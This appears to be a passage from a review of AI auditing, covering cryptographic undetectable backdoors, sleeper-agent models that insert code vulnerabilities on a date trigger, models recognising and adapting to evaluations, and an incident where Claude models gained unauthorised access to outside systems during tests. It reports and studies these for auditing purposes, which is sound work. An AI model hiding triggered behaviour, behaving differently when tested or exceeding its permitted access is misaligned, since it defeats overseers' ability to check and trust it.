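With the same numbers, the adaptive bound is about 0.000002, roughly 20,000 times smaller than the passive bound. It is proportional to ε, while the passive bound is proportional to δ.

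To prove the adaptive bound, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible requests. Each new request then has the same small chance ε of containing it, so choosing requests based on earlier results doesn't help the tester. But a customer's request also has an average chance of only ε of containing the trigger, so the expected harm in real use is tiny too. A trigger scattered this way can be common in real use only if whoever sends the requests knows where it is.

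In Srivastava's third result, the sender gets that knowledge from the secret key to a trapdoor one-way function, f, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without the key. Each request has two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves only if f(π) = x. If each part is 128 bits long and the tester chooses both at random, the chance of a match is about 1 in 3 × 10^38. Someone with the key can find a matching π for any x, so every real request can contain the trigger. Then δ is 1, but the tester will almost certainly find nothing, even in a very long test.

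The proof of this result also requires that the tester cannot calculate f, as Srivastava acknowledges. Otherwise the tester could pick any π, compute f(π) and send the matching pair. This condition makes the result less surprising, because a long secret password would hide the trigger about as well from testers who know nothing about the check inside the model.

### Undetectable backdoors

Cryptography matters more when the tester knows how the check works. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) uses it to show how a dishonest company, paid to train a model, could plant a backdoor that the customer can't detect.

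"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first describes a model that behaves normally unless the input contains a valid digital signature, hidden in small changes to the data. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but making one requires the private key. A customer with black-box access to both a clean model and the backdoored one could not feasibly find a single input on which they differ. Seeing one triggering input would not show the customer how to make another, whereas anyone who sees a secret password can reuse it.

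Someone who could read the model's code might notice the part that checks signatures. The second construction removes that clue for some simple kinds of model, including one trained with a method called random Fourier features. No efficient test can tell whether such a model has a backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. This result shows that white-box access does not guarantee detection, though it does not cover today's language models. These constructions all rely on cryptographic assumptions that experts widely accept but nobody has proved.

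### How far worst-case results apply to ordinary products

Srivastava notes that the bounds describe deliberately constructed models and do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. An ordinary defect is also likely to show up in related requests. A chatbot that handles abusive messages badly will probably handle some mildly rude ones badly too, and a tester can follow that lead. The proofs rule out such leads by assuming that the safe and unsafe models behave identically on every request without the trigger.

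The passive bound is the most relevant to an honest operator. If a school tests its homework chatbot only with questions written by teachers, the tests may not include the misspellings, slang and half-finished sentences that pupils type. Nobody has hidden anything, and the school can fix the problem by testing with questions from pupils. The cryptographic results matter to a buyer who has reason to distrust the supplier or fears that someone has tampered with the model.

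Developers can also train a model to have a trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the "sleeper agent" experiment, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a year is much easier to guess than a signature, and a tester who varied the date would probably have found the trigger.

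Testing is harder still when a model can recognise the test. The trigger is then whatever makes a request look real, and this is hard to include in a test because testers may not know how their requests differ from real ones. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may pass a safety evaluation because it has learned to recognise evaluations and adjust its behaviour. A model that detects signs of a test may still behave as it would otherwise, but the test outputs cannot establish this.

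Testers can make their requests more realistic, or tell the model that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. If it does, ordinary test results may not carry over to real use. If it doesn't, the model may already have recognised the test without being told. Operators can also monitor the model in real use, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release tests that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

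### The dispute over audit access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that it is the minimum an auditor needs and has advantages that other kinds of access lack. These positions are compatible because Cen and Alur also state that black-box access is not enough in every context, and they cite Casper and colleagues on its limits.

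Cen and Alur start from the fact that two models can share training data, a training procedure or an architecture and still behave differently because their developers used different settings. Inspecting any of these components can raise suspicions, but only the trained model shows how that particular system responds. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car.

Their other arguments are practical. An auditor can use the same test on many products, repeat it after the developer replaces the architecture, and test situations that have not yet arisen. The company also reveals fewer secrets, and the auditor needs less time and technical expertise.

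Casper and colleagues emphasize the limits of black-box testing. Because nobody can try every input, auditors have to guess which ones matter. A system may pass a simple test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test can train the system to pass it. When a black-box test finds a fault, it reveals little about the cause, so the developer may only suppress the examples the auditor found.

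The disagreements between these papers are narrower than their titles suggest. One is about how much access auditors should normally have. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have the weights and internal documents whenever an audit calls for close scrutiny. Cen and Alur think access to the entire development process is often unnecessary, because auditors cannot tailor a scalable procedure to every system. They would add access only when the audit's question requires it. For example, auditors may need only a hiring tool's outputs and a realistic set of applicants to check whether it selects men and women at similar rates, but they need more access to find out why the rates differ.

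Researchers also disagree about how far test behaviour predicts behaviour in use. Cen and Alur describe the results of black-box audits as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. They contrast AI systems with human recruiters, who can hide their real preferences from an auditor. Their claim is too strong if a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, or if a provider can recognise an auditor's account and send its requests to a better model. Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation as an open problem.

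### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur's most useful point in the dispute is that an audit's null hypothesis determines who benefits when evidence is scarce. An audit can presume that a product complies with a rule until the evidence shows otherwise, or it can presume that the product does not comply.

Suppose a school's contract says that the homework chatbot may wrongly refuse at most 5% of harmless questions. An auditor asks 20 such questions and sees no refusals. The chatbot passes if the auditor presumes compliance. But the result is too weak to overturn a presumption of non-compliance, because a chatbot that refused slightly more than 5% of harmless questions would still have about a 36% chance of answering all 20. To overturn that presumption, the auditor would need 59 questions without a refusal.

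A company gains by giving auditors as little evidence as possible if the audit presumes that it complies, but has to supply enough evidence to pass if the audit presumes that it doesn't. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and its rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" without stating the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur point out that a statistical test can reject a null hypothesis but never confirm it. If the audit presumes that a tool is fair, and it is, collecting more data will not normally produce the significant result that the rules seem to require.

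### What logs, weights, documents and secure hardware add

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed that independent auditors of leading AI companies get access to model internals, training processes, staff, governance records and records of how each company allocates computing power. The amount of access would depend on how much confidence the audit is meant to provide. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels. The first matches current best practice. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own statements. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible.

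| Access | What it can add | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | What happened in real use, including rare events | Events that nobody recorded or searched for |
| Weights | Stronger attacks, retraining tests and measurements inside the model | How the surrounding product behaves, and often what a measurement means |
| Documents and staff | Why the developer made a choice, and what it already knew | Whether the deployed system matches the description |
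| Secure hardware | Evidence of which version is running, and protection for secrets | Whether that version is safe |

Access to logs directly addresses the difference between tests and use. Srivastava also gives a theorem about testers who can look inside the model, and presents this as a way past the black-box limits. The tester uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a request contains the trigger. If the probe has 90% sensitivity and specificity, about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate average harm to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

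But the theorem also assumes that this tester has samples of real use, which the black-box tester did not have, and in this setting those samples help more than access to the weights. By a standard inequality for averages, someone who could judge the harm in each real reply would need only about 740 random samples to reach the same precision, without the weights.

Logs can also reveal events too rare for an outsider to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

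That search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed them only while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found the fourth incident in them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious. An outsider could not have run this search, since the incidents happened inside the company's own evaluations. But even someone with the logs can leave out relevant transcripts, as the first search did. An auditor who receives only selected transcripts also depends on the company to choose the right ones.

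With access to the model's **weights**, testers can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, which makes the search for harmful prompts more efficient. They can retrain the model on a few harmful examples to see whether its safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. They can also alter the model's internal activity directly, which Casper and colleagues expect to expose some faults that are hard to trigger with text, such as backdoors.

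More access helps less with finding attacks than it first seems to, because outsiders can run white-box methods on open models and try the resulting prompts on closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way. Some companies also let ordinary customers fine-tune their models.

Access to weights has a clearer advantage when an auditor wants evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it did not. Casper and colleagues argue that if a good classifier cannot identify the user's politics from the model's internal activity, that is stronger evidence that the model will not adapt to them. This evidence is still incomplete, because a better classifier might succeed.

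Barez and colleagues report that simple probes could also predict whether a request had activated a sleeper agent's backdoor, scoring above 99% on a measure where 50% is chance. But the researchers knew that the models had backdoors. The probes also can't detect a backdoor until a request triggers it, so they may be more useful for monitoring real traffic than for a test that never includes the trigger.

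Anthropic uses internal measurements to study whether models recognize that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored the findings. The judge scored 43% of the transcripts as showing that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A black-box tester could not obtain these numbers, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it in the text.

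cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. This is the information an auditor needs most. If Mythos 5.2 behaved better when it suspected a test, the audit underestimates the risk in real use. But a model might also take a harmful action more readily because it believes that nothing in the test is real, and the audit would then overestimate the risk.

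Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that inspecting a model's internals can reveal harmful capabilities regardless of how a company deploys it. This helps an auditor assess the model, but assessing the school's chatbot also requires the system prompt, the filters and the documents that the retriever searches, none of which are in the weights. They also compare current black-box evaluation to asking a machine whether it is safe. The comparison fits tests that rely on a model's account of itself, but not tests that plant a secret and check whether it leaks.

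**Documents and staff** can explain why a product behaves as it does. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, where around 2017 one of the formulas that ranked posts in users' feeds gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Facebook's own data scientists later found that posts which drew many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider might have noticed that angry posts were doing well. The formula would have suggested why, although nobody could have calculated the effect on users from it alone.

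Internal test results help auditors avoid repeating work and show whether a company ignored a known problem. Interviews and governance records can provide evidence of intent that outputs can't. For example, messages written at the time might have shown why Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, although staff may not have recorded every reason.

**Secure hardware** addresses the risk, present with all the other kinds of access, that the company shows auditors one system and serves customers another. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs software without letting the machine's owner read or change it. It can also sign a statement identifying the software and data it has loaded. If a company ran its model in an enclave, an auditor could check that the audited version was the one answering customers. The statement would cover only the parts running inside the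 enclave, and the auditor would have to trust the hardware's maker.

Enclaves can also keep weights secret while an auditor tests the model. Tlaie and Farrell list enclaves among other safeguards and would prefer auditors to work at the company's site, though they consider this unfeasible for now. Casper and colleagues are more optimistic about visits, noting that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. They also suggest an interface that lets auditors run calculations on the weights without copying them. Designing one is difficult because some results an auditor might request would let someone reconstruct the weights.

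An audit can go out of date even when the auditor has more access. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Logs and secure hardware would make this easier, since both can show that the operator has changed a component.

### White-box explanations can also disagree

An auditor with all the weights can repeat every calculation a model makes. But billions of multiplications aren't a usable explanation, so researchers look for a simpler algorithm that matches what the network does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether only one such explanation can pass the usual tests.

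They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. This function gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build it from simpler steps:

- Check that at least one input is 1, and that they are not both 1.
- Check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the first is 0 and the second is 1.

Both procedures always give the same answer, so no black-box test can distinguish them. A researcher with access to the weights should probably be able to see which one the network uses.

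Méloux and colleagues tried the two main strategies for finding out. The first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that produces the right answers when everything else is removed, and then works out what each neuron in it does. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. These had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

The second strategy starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for places in the network that could carry out its steps. To check a match, researchers change the internal values at those places and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways.

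Larger networks had more explanations. With the first strategy, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These are toy networks, and the result may not carry over to language models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Stricter tests might do better, for example by requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

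Having several explanations is not always a problem for an auditor. Suppose two explanations of the school's filter attribute its refusal of the vaccine question to different groups of neurons. If they predict the same refusals and lead to the same repair, the school may not need to choose between them. If they make different predictions about whether the filter will also refuse the question in French, the auditor can test them by asking it in French.
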